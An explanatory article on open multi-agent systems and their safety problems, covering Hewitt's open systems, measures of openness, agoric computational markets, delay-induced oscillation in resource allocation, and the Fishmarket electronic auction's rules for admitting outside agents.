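# Openness in multi-agent systems and the problems it raises for safe operation

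## What makes a multi-agent system open

In computer science, an agent is a program or robot that chooses its own actions in pursuit of goals. A multi-agent system is a set of agents that share an environment, so each agent's actions affect how the others fare. Such a system is open if agents can enter, change or leave while it runs and they do not all come from one designer. A closed system has a fixed set of agents, which its one designer knows in advance.

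Researchers have worked on open systems since the early 1980s, first for office software, later for electronic markets, transport and disaster response, and most recently for programs that use large language models to act for people on the web. Openness lets outsiders contribute skills and capacity that a single developer could not supply, and lets a newcomer replace a member that drops out. It also makes safety harder to ensure. Engineers normally make a system safe by designing its parts, testing them together and keeping control of the result, but nobody can do that for all the members of an open system. The practical question is what can replace that control, and how good the evidence is for each substitute.

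### One booking, two kinds of system

Suppose a householder with a broken boiler asks an assistant program to find a heating engineer for Thursday, for less than £150. The assistant sends the request to the scheduling programs of several heating firms, compares their offers and books one. The assistant and the schedulers are all agents, and the person or organisation each one acts for is its principal. The assistant's principal is the householder, and each scheduler's principal is its firm. The principals' interests overlap only partly. Both sides want a visit to take place, but the householder wants to pay little and the firm wants to fill its day with the best-paid jobs.

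A national heating company could run this as a closed system. The company would write the assistant and all the schedulers, test them together for a month before launch, and switch everything off if bookings began to go wrong.

The open version needs little more than a public message format. Any firm may connect a scheduler, whether it buys one from a supplier or writes its own. Say six firms take part on Monday. On Tuesday a seventh joins with a scheduler that nobody else has seen. On Wednesday one of the original six goes bankrupt with eleven visits still booked. On Thursday another firm installs an update, after which its scheduler accepts every job and cancels the less profitable ones an hour beforehand. By Thursday the householder's assistant, which worked well on Monday, is dealing with a different system, although nobody decided to change the system as a whole.

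### Hewitt's open systems

The term in this sense goes back to Carl Hewitt, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Hewitt had earlier developed the actor model, which describes a program as many small units that run at the same time and affect each other only by sending messages. In the MIT memo *Open Systems*, Hewitt and de Jong (1982) extended this idea from single programs to the software of whole organisations. They expected applications to depend on communication between subsystems that separate groups had developed independently because of competition, economics, geographical distance, and different goals and responsibilities. Better programming tools would not remove these causes, which lie in the organisations themselves. They also expected the subsystems to keep evolving after being connected.

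Hewitt and de Jong concluded from this that "there are no global objects." An engineer cannot count on a master database or an agreed vocabulary that every subsystem consults. The subsystems have only the ability to communicate in common. The heating firms, for example, share a message format, but one scheduler may treat "Thursday morning" as ending at noon and another as ending at one o'clock, and no central record settles the matter.

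An organisation without such a record still has to act, often on conflicting information. In *Offices Are Open Systems*, Hewitt (1986) addressed this problem by proposing to treat due process "as a central activity in organizational information processing", in the words of the MIT memo version (1987). Due process is a legal term for the fair procedures a court must follow before it decides.

*Organizational Semantics* (Hewitt, 1987), a draft paper, describes organisations as holding many "microtheories", which are small, internally consistent models such as a spreadsheet that forecasts sales. These microtheories often contradict each other. In Hewitt's example, one could deduce from a microtheory about emergency shutdown that the Diablo Canyon nuclear power plant in California would be safe on 1 July 1987, and from a microtheory about meltdown that it would not. Logic works well within each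 microtheory but provides no way to choose between them. Merging the two makes things worse, because in standard logic any statement follows from a contradiction. Recommendations for action conflict in the same way. For example, a model of profits may support raising a price while a model of market share supports leaving it alone.

Due process, as Hewitt described it, means gathering the competing views, weighing them, negotiating, and recording the decision. The record includes the grounds for the decision, such as a predicted benefit, a standing policy, the duties of a particular role, or precedent, and who must deal with any problems that follow. Assigning this responsibility is useful for safety because an open system has no overall designer to whom people can take every fault. The process can fail to produce a decision in time, which Hewitt compared to a jury not returning a verdict,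 so that the judge has to declare a mistrial.

This proposal had little testing behind it. Hewitt acknowledged that researchers had built only very small systems of this kind, and he left open whether an effective organisation of computers would need components with the mental abilities of individual people.

In 1991 Hewitt and Jeff Inman named the programme "open systems science", in an article whose title presented it as a move away from "intelligent agents". Hewitt (2009), in *A historical perspective on developing foundations for iInfo information systems*, still objected that researchers modelled software agents on a single human mind, with beliefs, desires and plans, and argued that large systems should copy human organisations, with their lines of authority, accountability and record keeping. Hewitt also wrote that the old agent technology had more or less disappeared from large-scale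 software. Language-model agents have since reversed that trend, which makes the argument about organisation more relevant than it was in 2009.

### The bank account

The 1987 draft also gives a small worked example of why an open system's behaviour is hard to determine in advance, even when every part works correctly.

In Hewitt's example, a bank account holding 100 belongs to Clark, and two other people, Ueda and Shapiro, have access to it. The account handles one message at a time. If the balance covers a withdrawal request, the program pays out, subtracts the amount and issues a receipt. Otherwise it sends an overdraft notice and leaves the balance unchanged.

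Ueda now asks for 70 at the same time as Shapiro asks for 80. If Ueda's message arrives first, the account pays 70 and the balance falls from 100 to 30. Shapiro's request then exceeds the balance, and Shapiro gets an overdraft notice. If Shapiro's message arrives first, the account pays 80 and the balance falls to 20, which is too little to cover Ueda's request.

Someone who knows the program, the opening balance and both requests still cannot deduce which of these will happen. The deduction needs a further premise about which message arrived first, which Hewitt called an arrival order assumption, and the existing premises do not support one order over the other. Knowing the timing more precisely does not help much either. Someone who learns that the two messages arrived within two femtoseconds of each other is less able to predict the result than someone who knows only that they arrived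 within two microseconds. Hewitt tied this to Heisenberg's indeterminacy principle, though the point does not seem to require quantum physics.

The example was part of Hewitt's long dispute with Robert Kowalski, a founder of logic programming, who held that deduction could subsume computation. According to Hewitt's paper *Actor Model of Computation* (2010), the dispute began in earnest with his "The Challenge of Open Systems" in 1985. Kowalski replied in 1988 with "Logic-Based Open Systems".

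Deduction is still useful for safety in this example. Whichever message arrives first, exactly one of the two withdrawals succeeds and the balance never drops below zero. Both facts follow from the rule that the account checks its balance before it pays, so anyone can prove them beforehand, but nobody can prove who will get the money. An engineer may therefore be able to guarantee limits on what a system will do without being able to predict the particular result.

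Even that guarantee holds only if one component receives every request. Suppose instead that Ueda's branch and Shapiro's branch each kept a copy of the balance and reconciled the copies overnight. Each branch would find a balance of 100 and pay out, and by morning the balance would be minus 50. The single account is, in effect, a small global object, the kind Hewitt and de Jong said large open systems would have to do without.

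Users arrive in some order in both open and closed systems. The designer of a closed system can often set that order, for example by giving each user a time slot. When the users are strangers running their own software, as in an open system, someone first has to get them to accept the slots.

### Later definitions

Hewitt's work on open systems was mainly about organisations and conflicting information. The researchers who began to study multi-agent systems as a type of software architecture wanted something narrower, a property they could look for in a design. One of them, Onn Shehory, asked in *Architectural Properties of Multi agent Systems* (1998) when such a system is the right choice, given that a simpler program might do the job. In *Software architecture attributes of multi-agent systems* (2001), Shehory examined the architecture of three existing systems.

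*A generic model for representing openness in multi-agent systems* (Hattab and Lejouad Chaari, 2021) traces how the definition of openness developed. Shehory defined it as the capacity to introduce new agents, which leaves out departures. In 2003, Calmet and colleagues also described an open society as one that allows for extensions, and they did not require newcomers to have definite or relevant goals. By 2007, Valckenaers and colleagues were counting agents that leave as well as agents that enter. The broadest definition is also the oldest of these. Vercouter in 2000, and later Boissier and colleagues in 2004, included the addition, removal and evolution of members, where evolution means that an agent gains new capabilities or loses old ones.

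Evolution is at least as much of a safety problem as arrival. A cautious assistant can treat a new heating firm with suspicion because the firm is visibly new. But the firm that updated its scheduler on Thursday kept its name, address and good record, so the assistant had no visible sign that its behaviour had changed.

Hattab and Lejouad Chaari sort definitions of openness into three aspects. Structural openness is the addition and removal of agents, which the observer treats as black boxes. Functional openness covers changes in tasks, roles, and the agents' own goals and abilities. Interactional openness concerns how agents can work together through common protocols, vocabularies and norms (rules about what an agent in a given role may or must do).

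Current research on planning and machine learning divides the subject differently. *PLATO* (Saleh Abadi, Soh and colleagues, 2026), a paper about a learning method for changing teams, distinguishes task openness, agent openness and frame openness. In its wildfire example, task openness occurs when a new fire breaks out and every firefighting agent gains a new action, putting out that fire. Agent openness occurs when a firefighter runs out of suppressant and withdraws, shrinking the team. Frame openness, which some researchers call type openness, means that an agent stays but its goals, preferences or capabilities change. It is the least understood of the three, and *PLATO* leaves it for future work.

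The two schemes overlap, though not completely:

| What changes | Hattab and Lejouad Chaari | Planning and learning research | In the boiler example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which agents are present | Structural openness | Agent openness | A seventh firm joins; another goes bankrupt |
| What there is to do | Functional openness | Task openness | A cold spell triples the number of broken boilers |
| What members want or can do | Functional openness | Frame openness | After an update, a scheduler cancels the cheaper jobs |
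| How members deal with each other | Interactional openness | No separate term | Two firms disagree about when "morning" ends |

The gap in the last row is probably there because one team writes all the agents in much of the learning research. The firefighters in PLATO come and go, but they all follow a single policy trained by the same researchers, so they can be assumed to understand each other and have the same goals. Hewitt and de Jong, however, considered independent development central to openness. A system can have a changing membership without having independent designers, and a method that handles changing membership well may not handle independent design, so readers need to check which one a given result is about.

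Under any definition, an open system needs a way to track which agents are present. Hattab and Lejouad Chaari describe three arrangements. In a centralised one, a newcomer registers its abilities and needs with a special agent, the broker. In a distributed one, the newcomer broadcasts a message to all the other agents and asks for their knowledge in return. A hybrid divides the system into groups, and the broker assigns each newcomer to a group, where it introduces itself to the other members. The broker is a single point of failure, and broadcasting creates a heavy message load as the number of agents grows. All three arrangements also depend on departing agents to report that they are leaving. The bankrupt heating firm might do so, but a firm whose server has suddenly failed will not.

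### Openness as a matter of degree

Few systems are open to everyone on any terms. In *Modularity and Openness in Modeling Multi-Agent Systems*, Jamroga, Męski and Szreter (2013) proposed a way to measure how open a given design is. Their method adds a new agent to a model of the system and counts the fewest changes needed for the enlarged model to satisfy some requirement, such as fair access to a resource. Removing the new agent is not an allowed change. A score of zero means that the agent can join without further changes, while a high score means that designers must first rework a good part of the system. The same method applies when an agent leaves.

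The measure was tried on a standard puzzle, the dining cryptographers problem. Some cryptographers are having dinner, and either one of them or their employer is paying the bill. They want to find out which, without revealing the payer if it is one of them. Each pair of neighbours around the table tosses a coin that only those two can see, so each person sees two coins. Everybody then announces whether their two coins match or differ, except that a cryptographer who is paying announces the opposite. In a circle of coins, the number of places where neighbouring coins differ is always even, so an odd number of "differ" announcements means that one of the cryptographers is paying, but does not reveal which one.

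How much work it takes to seat one more cryptographer depends on how the group communicates:

- If every pair uses a private channel, the newcomer needs links to everyone. With n cryptographers already present, this takes 10n + 54 changes to the model, or 84 for a table of three and 1,054 for a table of a hundred.
- If everyone announces to the whole table, the number is 54, however many people are already there. Ten of these changes re-link the newcomer's neighbours, and the other 44 update the parts of the model that select the payer and count the announcements.
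- If the cryptographers have no identifiers and find their own neighbours on the spot, the number is zero.

The drop from 54 to zero is important. Jamroga and colleagues point out that with any score above zero, someone has to work out a correct procedure for admitting agents, and that admitting a whole group can multiply the work. With a score of zero, agents can join whenever they arrive, and no one has to maintain the system for them.

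Openness also depends on what kind of agent is joining. In another of their examples, trains share a tunnel that has room for one train at a time, and a controller gives permission to enter. The system should accommodate an extra train easily. An extra controller is harder to accommodate, because two controllers might each let a train in at the same moment.

Safety conditions are part of the requirement θ, and they affect how open a system is. The railway may be very open if θ requires only that a new train can send and receive messages, but it may need a lot of rework before it can admit any new train if θ requires that two trains never meet in the tunnel. Calling a system "open" without stating the requirement leaves out what a safety engineer most needs to know.

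Jamroga and colleagues applied the measure only to textbook models and left a formal study of its properties for later. It also counts only the work of redesign, on the assumption that newcomers behave as their models describe. One dinner guest who lies about the coins will turn an odd total into an even one, and the version that needs no redesign is the easiest for such a guest to join.

Openness in this sense is unrelated to open-source software, whose code anyone may inspect and reuse under its licence. A heating firm can connect a scheduler with secret code to an open system, and a warehouse full of robots running on open-source code is a closed system if the company that runs it excludes everyone else's robots. In an older technical usage, an open system is any process that interacts with an environment, which would include a thermostat.

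### What safety engineering can no longer assume

The usual methods for making a lift or a signalling system safe depend on assumptions so ordinary that engineers seldom need to state them. Openness in a multi-agent system weakens or removes at least six of these assumptions.

- Known members: in a closed system the engineer can list every component and assess each one. A risk assessment of the heating market completed on Monday covers six firms, and on Tuesday there are seven.

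- Tested behaviour: a test is informative only if the component goes on behaving as it did during the test. Hattab and Lejouad Chaari report work by Artikis and colleagues on agents that disobey a system's specification because this serves their own goals, as the scheduler does when it cancels cheap jobs, or that fail to comply for reasons beyond their control.

- Stable identity: blame, trust and repair all require that today's member can be matched with yesterday's. In the version of the cryptographers' dinner without identifiers, a guest who spoiled one round could sit down for the next as a newcomer.

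- Shared goals: the parts of a closed system all serve the same owner, whereas Miller and Drexler, who proposed markets as a foundation for open systems in *Markets and Computation* (1988), described software that "serves different owners pursuing different goals". The householder's assistant and the firm's scheduler may both work perfectly and still pull in opposite directions over the price.

- Lasting commitments: a plan that depends on several agents works only if they stay until it is finished. Chandrasekaran, Eck and colleagues (2016), in *Individual Planning in Open and Typed Agent Systems*, give the case of a firefighting unit that runs out of water and leaves, and cannot radio the others to tell them, so that they may go on planning around help that is no longer there.

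- Someone able to stop the whole: the operator of a closed system can shut it down when all else fails. The national heating company could switch off every scheduler it owned, but in the open market whoever runs the directory of firms can only remove a faulty scheduler from the list, while the program keeps running on its owner's machine and keeps writing to every customer whose address it already has.

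## Computational markets at Xerox PARC: prices, delays and instability

In 1988 Bernardo Huberman, a physicist at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) in California, edited a book of papers about large numbers of programs that share computers without a central controller. In one chapter, Mark Miller and Eric Drexler proposed that such programs should buy and sell computing resources. In another, Huberman and Tad Hogg presented a mathematical model of programs competing for resources, in which the system as a whole can swing back and forth even though each program makes a reasonable choice. A market of programs can be stable in this model, but only if the programs' information is fresh relative to the speed at which they act on it.

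### Property, prices and rent

Miller and Drexler called a software system that runs on market mechanisms "agoric", from *agora*, the Greek word for a meeting place and market. Its members are objects, by which they meant self-contained programs that communicate by messages, from small routines to large databases.

*Markets and Computation* starts from encapsulation, which shields a program's internal data so that other programs have to send it a request instead of reading or changing the data themselves. Programmers had adopted encapsulation to stop one part of a program from accidentally corrupting another part's data. Miller and Drexler saw it as a reinvention of property rights, because it gives each author a protected space in which to plan without knowing what everyone else intends. They added a strict rule that one object can send messages to another only if it was given access by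 its creator, was given access by an object that already had it, or created the other object itself. A computer can make this rule impossible to break, whereas human law can mostly only punish violations afterwards.

Miller and Drexler wanted to extend ownership to processor time and memory. Many computers gave every running process an equal turn on the processor. If ten owners run one process each, each owner gets 10% of the processor's time. If one of them starts nine more processes, that owner gets 10 turns out of 19, or 53%, and the others drop to about 5% each. Equal turns therefore reward whoever starts the most processes, which may not matter much among colleagues but does among strangers.

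In the agoric version, the owners of machines charge the programs that run on them. Each program passes its costs on to whoever uses it, and may add a royalty for its author. *Incentive Engineering*, a companion paper, explains how the charging could work. An auction sells each slice of processor time to the highest bidder, who pays the amount of the second-highest bid. Bidders therefore have no reason to bid less than the slice is worth to them, since a lower bid could lose the auction but would not reduce the price. A program needs the processor to change its bid, so while it waits, the auction raises the bid at a rate the program chose beforehand.

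Programs pay rent for the memory they occupy, and the memory's owner evicts any program that cannot pay. A program that others rely on covers its rent by charging them a retainer fee. This lets companies that do not trust each other clear out useless programs. Suppose three useless programs on three companies' machines refer to each other in a ring. Each company can see that an outside program still refers to its own, so none of them deletes anything. Under the rent system, the programs receive no income from outside the ring, so they run out of money and the memory owners evict them. The drawback is that every program has to be ready for a program it relies on to disappear.

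Miller and Drexler expected prices to coordinate parties who know little about each other. If a program's service sells for more than its inputs cost, the program is probably adding value, because the prices of the inputs reflect what other users would have paid for them. The program's author does not need to know who those users are or what they want. But machines that distrusted each other could exchange money securely only through a third machine that both trusted as a bank. A newcomer without a record could post a cash bond, but only if both sides trusted someone to hold the money and judge the work.

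There was little evidence for computational markets in 1988. Miller and Drexler cited laboratory auctions in which people limited to making and accepting simple bids soon reached efficient prices, and Spencer Star's similar results with simple programs. No agoric open system existed yet. They thought this was because small systems did not need one and the accounting would have used more resources than it saved. They also expected large companies of programs to keep central planning inside and trade only with outsiders, as human firms do.

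### A working market

*Spawn* (Waldspurger, Hogg and colleagues, 1992) described a real market at PARC that auctioned idle time on networked workstations. The buyers were large simulations that could split into many parts, each of which bid for its own machine.

The market worked well in small tests. In one run with six machines, money entered at a total rate of $0.06 per second, so the expected price was $0.01 per second on each machine. The measured average was $0.0098, with fluctuations of about 13%. In another run, the researchers doubled the total funding by adding a third task after 671 seconds, without having to redesign anything. The new task won its first auction 75 seconds later, and the average price soon doubled from $0.0033 to $0.0067.

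Prices in individual auctions were less steady. In a test with three bidders whose funds grew by $1, $2 and $3 a round, the price averaged $6 but swung repeatedly between $3 and $8. Waldspurger and colleagues suggested dropping the auction and dividing a machine's time in proportion to each task's funding.

Spawn is weak evidence about strangers, however, because the researchers ran their own simulations and made no attempt to protect the market from users who forged currency or cheated. Unexpected departures were also a problem. A part of a simulation that finished normally could hand its subtasks to another manager program, but if a machine failed, the user's application had to recover by itself.

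### Agents acting on old information

Huberman and Hogg's model concerns a simpler situation than a full market. Many agents choose between two resources, and can change their minds. In the boiler example from the previous section, the resources could be two heating firms, and the agents could be householders' assistants that repeatedly decide which firm to use. A directory publishes how busy the firms are, but its figures are out of date. The model is

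df/dt = α(ρ(f(t − τ)) − f(t)).

Here f(t) is the share of agents using resource 1 at time t, and the rest use resource 2. The delay τ is the age of the agents' information, so f(t − τ) is the share they see. Each agent reconsiders its choice at random moments, on average α times per unit of time. The function ρ gives the share of reconsidering agents that prefer resource 1, given the share they see using it. If 70% of reconsidering agents prefer resource 1 while 50% of all agents are using it, f rises at a rate of 0.2α.

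The shape of ρ depends on the payoffs. Let G₁ and G₂ be what an agent gets from each resource at a given level of use. Agents estimate each payoff with a random error, whose standard deviation is σ. As Youssefmir and Huberman, in *Clustered Volatility in Multiagent Dynamics*, write it,

ρ(f) = ½[1 + erf((G₁(f) − G₂(1 − f))/2σ)],

where erf is the error function, an S-shaped curve that comes from the normal distribution. If both resources pay the same, half of the agents who reconsider choose each. If resource 1 pays much more than the typical error, nearly all of them choose it.

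The system is at equilibrium when ρ(f) = f, because then as many agents switch to resource 1 as leave it. The effect of a small disturbance depends on k, the slope of ρ at that point. When crowding makes a resource less attractive, k is negative. If k is −2, the share of agents who prefer the resource falls by two percentage points when they see one extra point of use.

### When oscillation begins

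Let x be a small deviation from equilibrium. A deviation in what the agents see changes their preferences by k times as much, so the model becomes

dx/dt = α(k·x(t − τ) − x(t)).

Trying a solution of the form e^(λt) gives

λ + α = αk·e^(−λτ).

The deviation dies out if every solution λ has a negative real part, and grows if any has a positive one. At the boundary between the two, λ = iω, which describes an oscillation of constant size with angular frequency ω. Substituting this and separating the real and imaginary parts gives two conditions:

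α = αk·cos(ωτ) and ω = −αk·sin(ωτ).

Squaring and adding them gives ω² + α² = α²k², so ω = α√(k² − 1). The condition on the real parts also gives cos(ωτ) = 1/k. The critical delay is therefore

τ = arccos(1/k) / (α√(k² − 1)).

The formula requires k to be below −1. If k is between −1 and 0, the agents react too weakly for any delay to start a lasting oscillation.

With k = −2 and α = 1, arccos(−½) is 2.094 and √3 is 1.732, so the critical delay is about 1.21. If the assistants reconsider once an hour on average, oscillation begins once the directory is about 73 minutes out of date. Many assistants then move to the quieter firm, keep arriving after it has become the busier one, and later all move back. If the assistants reconsider twice as often, the limit halves to about 36 minutes. Making every agent faster can therefore destabilise a stable system, even though each owner sees the faster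 program as an improvement.

### Oscillation, chaos and being stuck

With larger delays or stronger reactions, the oscillation can become chaotic, meaning it never repeats and tiny differences in the starting state lead to very different results later. *Learning in Multi-level Stochastic games with Delayed Information* (2013) reports that Jeffrey Kephart, Hogg and Huberman compared the equation with simulations in 1989 and found that the two agreed. The paper lists the possible outcomes as stability, damped or persistent oscillation, and chaos.

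In a later example, Youssefmir and Huberman used payoffs of G₁(f) = 4 + 7f − 5.333f² for resource 1 and 7 − 3(1 − f) for resource 2, where f is the share of agents using resource 1, with α = 1 and σ = 0.25. With perfect information, the payoffs are equal when 75% of agents use resource 1. At σ = 0.25, the equilibrium is about 70% and k is about −3.4, so the critical delay is 0.57. Initially, 99% of the agents used information that was 5 time units old, almost nine times the critical delay, and the share using resource 1 fluctuated chaotically.

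In the same equations, if σ rises from 0.25 to 1, so that agents judge the payoffs four times less accurately, k becomes about −0.7 and no delay can destabilise the equilibrium. About 62% of agents now use resource 1, and the average payoff is 6.13, slightly below the best possible 6.25. The errors help because they differ between agents, so the agents no longer all switch resources at once. Giving everyone a more precise report that is just as old could therefore make the system less stable.

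A system can also perform badly without oscillating, so someone who watched only for oscillation would miss the problem. This may happen when a resource becomes more useful as more agents adopt it, as with a file format. Suppose format 1 has a payoff of 1.2 times its share of users, format 2 has a payoff equal to its share, and σ is again 0.25. If almost everyone starts with format 2, almost everyone stays there, although all would get a 20% higher payoff with format 1. The others would follow only if about 42% of agents happened, through random choices, to use format 1 at the same time. The state in which most agents use format 2 is metastable, meaning it eventually ends but may last very long, and the expected wait grows roughly exponentially with the number of agents.

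### Rewarding the strategies that work

Hogg and Huberman proposed a remedy for oscillation and chaos in *Controlling chaos in distributed systems* (1991). It gives more followers to strategies that do well, which turns a nearly uniform population into a diverse one. In the version that Youssefmir and Huberman describe, it works as follows:

1. Agents can choose among several strategies, each of which uses information of a different age. The example had 100 strategies, with delays from 5 to 45.

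2. At random moments, on average γ times per unit of time, each agent reconsiders its strategy. The chance that it picks a given strategy equals the share of the total payoff that the strategy's users are earning. If 10% of agents use a strategy and together earn 15% of the payoff, 15% of those who reconsider will choose it, and its following grows.

3. While the system oscillates, some strategies earn more than others. Information that is exactly one cycle old, for instance, gives a good picture of the present, because the system has returned to the same state. Agents that use it avoid the resource that is about to become crowded.

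4. As agents spread over different delays, they react at different times and their reactions partly cancel out. The oscillation shrinks until the system reaches a stable equilibrium.

In the example, where γ = 1, the chaotic fluctuations died away and the system settled. This did not require any agent to understand the whole system or a controller to choose the right mix of delays.

But when Youssefmir and Huberman simulated 5,000 individual agents, sudden bursts of oscillation kept interrupting the calm. They traced the bursts to the reward. At equilibrium the fresh and stale strategies earn the same reward, so it no longer favours a good mix over a bad one. The mix drifts at random until it is no longer stable and a burst begins. The better strategies earn more and win back agents only once the burst has begun. In runs with 2,000 agents and delays of 0, 3 and 5, slow switching (γ = 0.01)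 produced rare but long bursts, while fast switching (γ = 0.2) produced frequent short ones.

### A steady inflow of newcomers

These simulations kept the same agents throughout, but agents in an open system come and go. Suppose a fraction μ of the agents leaves in each unit of time and the same number of newcomers replaces them. Newcomers have no record of which strategies have earned rewards, so they start with whatever strategies their designers chose. At equilibrium the reward has no effect on the mix of strategies, and even a small inflow gradually moves that mix towards the newcomers' mix.

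Suppose again that k = −2 and α = 1, and that agents use either current information or information that is 5 time units old. The system is stable at any delay as long as at least 25% of agents use current information. If 50% do so at first, 1% of agents are replaced per time unit, and all the newcomers rely on the old figures in the directory, the share using current information falls to 25% after 69 time units. After about 80 it reaches 22%, and oscillation begins even though every agent has behaved as its author intended.

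The reward can then start to repair the mix, but only if it acts faster than the turnover. The strategy that uses current information recovers only if its users earn at least a fraction μ/γ more than the average. This is 5% when γ = 0.2, which seems achievable during a large oscillation, but when γ = 0.01 they would have to earn twice the average.

Youssefmir and Huberman's own analysis also supports this. They let agents sometimes choose a strategy at random, which has the same mathematical effect as adding newcomers split equally among the strategies. This makes bursts more likely if the equal mix is unstable, but moves the system in a safe direction if the mix is stable.

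So the 1991 remedy works with a steady inflow of newcomers only under certain conditions. It works if the newcomers bring a stable mix of strategies, or if each one copies the strategy of a randomly chosen member, since copying leaves the mix unchanged on average. If the newcomers all use the same stale source, the reward may end each burst but cannot prevent the next. Many newcomers might well share a source, for example because they bought their software from the same supplier. Copying is also difficult when competing firms keep their methods secret.

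### Controlling the resource instead

Some remedies do not depend on agents discovering better strategies. In *Collective Behavior of Distributed Systems in Manufacturing Environments*, Nasiff-Hadad, Yen and colleagues (2004) extended the model to more agents and resources and stabilised it with a filter that smooths the response over time. The filter seems suitable for a factory, where the owner can install it everywhere.

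Klein, Metzler and Bar-Yam (2008), in *Handling Resource Oscillations Through Selective Misinformation*, objected to any remedy that depends on how the agents choose, including Hogg's, because the operator of an open system does not control the agents' design. In their alternative, each resource rejects new requests at random, with a probability proportional to its current load, and a rejected agent tries the other resource. The busier resource therefore rejects a larger share of its requests, which counteracts the rush towards it.

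They tested this with 20 agents and two resources that worked like supermarket checkouts. Each task and each message took 20 time units. The table shows the average time to complete a task, with its standard deviation, over 100 runs of 4,000 time units. The percentage in brackets is the share of requests rejected.

| Age of information | No rejection | Constant use of rejection | Rejection only when oscillation is detected |
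|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 160 ± 4 | 160 ± 6 (33%) | 160 ± 4 (0%) |
| 50 | 160 ± 7 | 160 ± 6 (34%) | 160 ± 6 (29%) |
| 100 | 167 ± 8 | 161 ± 6 (35%) | 161 ± 6 (33%) |

Rejecting a third of requests sped up the average task when information was old, but only added variation when it was current. Klein and colleagues therefore had each resource check its recent load for regular cycles and reject requests only when it found them. The resources also compared their loads to avoid mistaking a general change in demand for oscillation. If both loads rise and fall together, demand is changing, but if one rises as the other falls, delay is the likely cause.

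The gains were larger in a second test, where the resources resembled cinemas whose best seats go first. Information 100 units old reduced average seat quality from 9.6 to 7.6, and constant rejection brought it back to 9.6. But the resources rejected 66% of requests and completed 300 tasks instead of 331.

This method suits an open system better than the 1991 reward because newcomers need no record or particular strategy. But it assumes that an agent sends one request at a time, and an agent that sent every request to both resources could avoid much of the effect. The resources' owners must also cooperate. A heating firm paid by the job has little reason to turn customers away to make the whole market run more smoothly, unless someone with authority over the market makes it a condition of taking part.

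## The electronic fish market: letting strangers in under rules

An auction house has that kind of authority, because nobody can buy there without accepting its procedure. In the 1990s, researchers at the IIIA, a Spanish public institute for artificial intelligence near Barcelona, built an electronic auction house called Fishmarket. They took its procedure from the fish market in Blanes, a port on the Catalan coast. Fishmarket's buyers and sellers could be people or programs, and the institute did not have to write or inspect the programs. Noriega's *Agent Mediated Auctions* (1997) describes both markets.

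Fishmarket is the standard example of a permeable organisation, which outsiders can join and leave through defined roles without changes to its rules. A role sets what its holder may and must do. Outsiders can only be buyers or sellers. The auction house's own programs fill the other six roles: a market boss, an auctioneer, and an admitter and a manager for each side of the market. Adding a buyer therefore requires no redesign, but adding a second auctioneer would, much like adding a controller to Jamroga and colleagues' railway tunnel.

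### A buyer's visit

Suppose a restaurant sends a program to buy fish. The program passes through several scenes, which are structured conversations with a fixed set of permitted messages.

1. The program asks the buyer admitter to register it. The admitter turns away any buyer that the market has already expelled and sends the others to the delivery room.

2. In the delivery room, the program states how much credit it wants, and the buyer manager opens an account for that amount.

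3. The program moves to the auction hall, where it receives the public information about the goods and the participants. It can enter or leave the hall between rounds but not during one, so that every buyer in the hall gets the same chance to answer each price.

4. It bids for as many boxes as it likes.

5. To leave, it returns to the delivery room and asks to settle. The buyer manager lists its purchases, releases the unspent credit and clears the account. The program may come back later, but it then has to open a new account.

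The program never deals directly with the staff or with other buyers. All its messages pass through a governor, a program that the auction house owns and attaches to each outsider. The governor passes on a message if the buyer's role allows it at that moment. Otherwise it blocks the message and notifies the buyer. If the rules require an answer by a deadline and none comes, the governor gives a default answer. Noriega based the idea on the remote controls in Blanes, whose single button lets a buyer accept the current price but send nothing else.

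The auctioneer calls prices in descending order. Cortés and Rodríguez-Aguilar (2000), in *Trading Agents in Auction-based Tournaments*, describe a round as an algorithm with six adjustable numbers: the price step, the pause between prices, the pause between rounds, the maximum number of successive collisions, the fine for a bid the buyer cannot cover, and the price increase when the auctioneer has to offer a box again.

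For example, a box might have a starting price of 100 and a reserve price of 60, below which the seller will not sell. The price falls by 2 at a time, the fine is 20% of the price, and a repeated offer starts 20% higher. The restaurant's program has 100 in credit.

- At 80, the program and a rival both bid. This is a collision, so neither gets the box and the auctioneer starts again at 96. If the bidders keep colliding until they reach the limit, the auctioneer picks one of them at random. Without this rule, two programs with the same strategy might collide forever.

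- At 84, only the restaurant's program bids. The buyer manager confirms that its credit covers the price, and the auctioneer sells it the box. It has 16 left.

- The program bids 70 for a second box, which it cannot afford. The buyer manager fines it 14, leaving 2, and the auctioneer offers the box again at 84.

- The price falls to 70 and the program makes the same bid. This time it cannot pay the fine either. The auctioneer expels it, the auction house keeps the last 2, and the admitter will refuse it from now on.

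If the price reaches 60 and nobody bids, the auctioneer withdraws the box.

These rules handle many sudden departures without any special procedure. A buyer that crashes during a round makes no bid. A buyer that crashes just after winning has already paid, because the buyer manager deducts the price before the auctioneer announces the sale. But this protects the sellers only if the credit is real. In the 1997 design a buyer opened a credit line by declaring an amount, and Noriega called the admission and settlement rules "rather artificial". Expulsion has little effect if the restaurant can register the same program under another name.

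### Blocking a bid or punishing it

In the real market in Blanes, a buyer's remote control does not work when the price exceeds the buyer's remaining credit. This is regimentation, which makes a forbidden action impossible. Miller and Drexler's rule about which objects could send messages to each other was also regimentation. Fishmarket's fine for bidding without cover is enforcement, which allows the action and penalises it afterwards.

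Regimentation is safer in one respect, since a bid that exceeds the buyer's credit never reaches the auctioneer. But it takes a choice away from the buyer, and sometimes it also hurts the seller, because the blocked buyer may be the one willing to pay the most and may have plenty of money in the bank. At Blanes, a buyer can therefore ask for more credit during a round. If the buyer has a good record, the staff grant it and the auctioneer sells the lot again by voice. Noriega concluded from such cases that a market should not automate a decision merely to reduce the staff's discretion.

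Enforcement leaves the choice with the agent, but some harm may occur before the penalty. The penalty must also be large enough. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, give a condition for deterring firms from colluding,

pS ≥ Δπ,

where Δπ is the extra profit per round from colluding, p is the probability that the violation leads to a penalty, and S is the expected loss if it does. If collusion earns an extra 100 and leads to a penalty one time in four, the penalty has to cost at least 400.

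By the same reasoning, fines have a weakness in an open system. In Fishmarket, p is close to 1 because the buyer manager checks every bid that is about to win. But S cannot exceed the buyer's remaining credit plus the value it places on future access to the market. The restaurant's program had 2 left in credit when it made its last bid, so if it was about to leave for good, it had almost nothing to lose. A bad reputation also penalizes only an agent that expects to trade again. High turnover therefore weakens enforcement but not regimentation, which works equally well however long an agent plans to stay.

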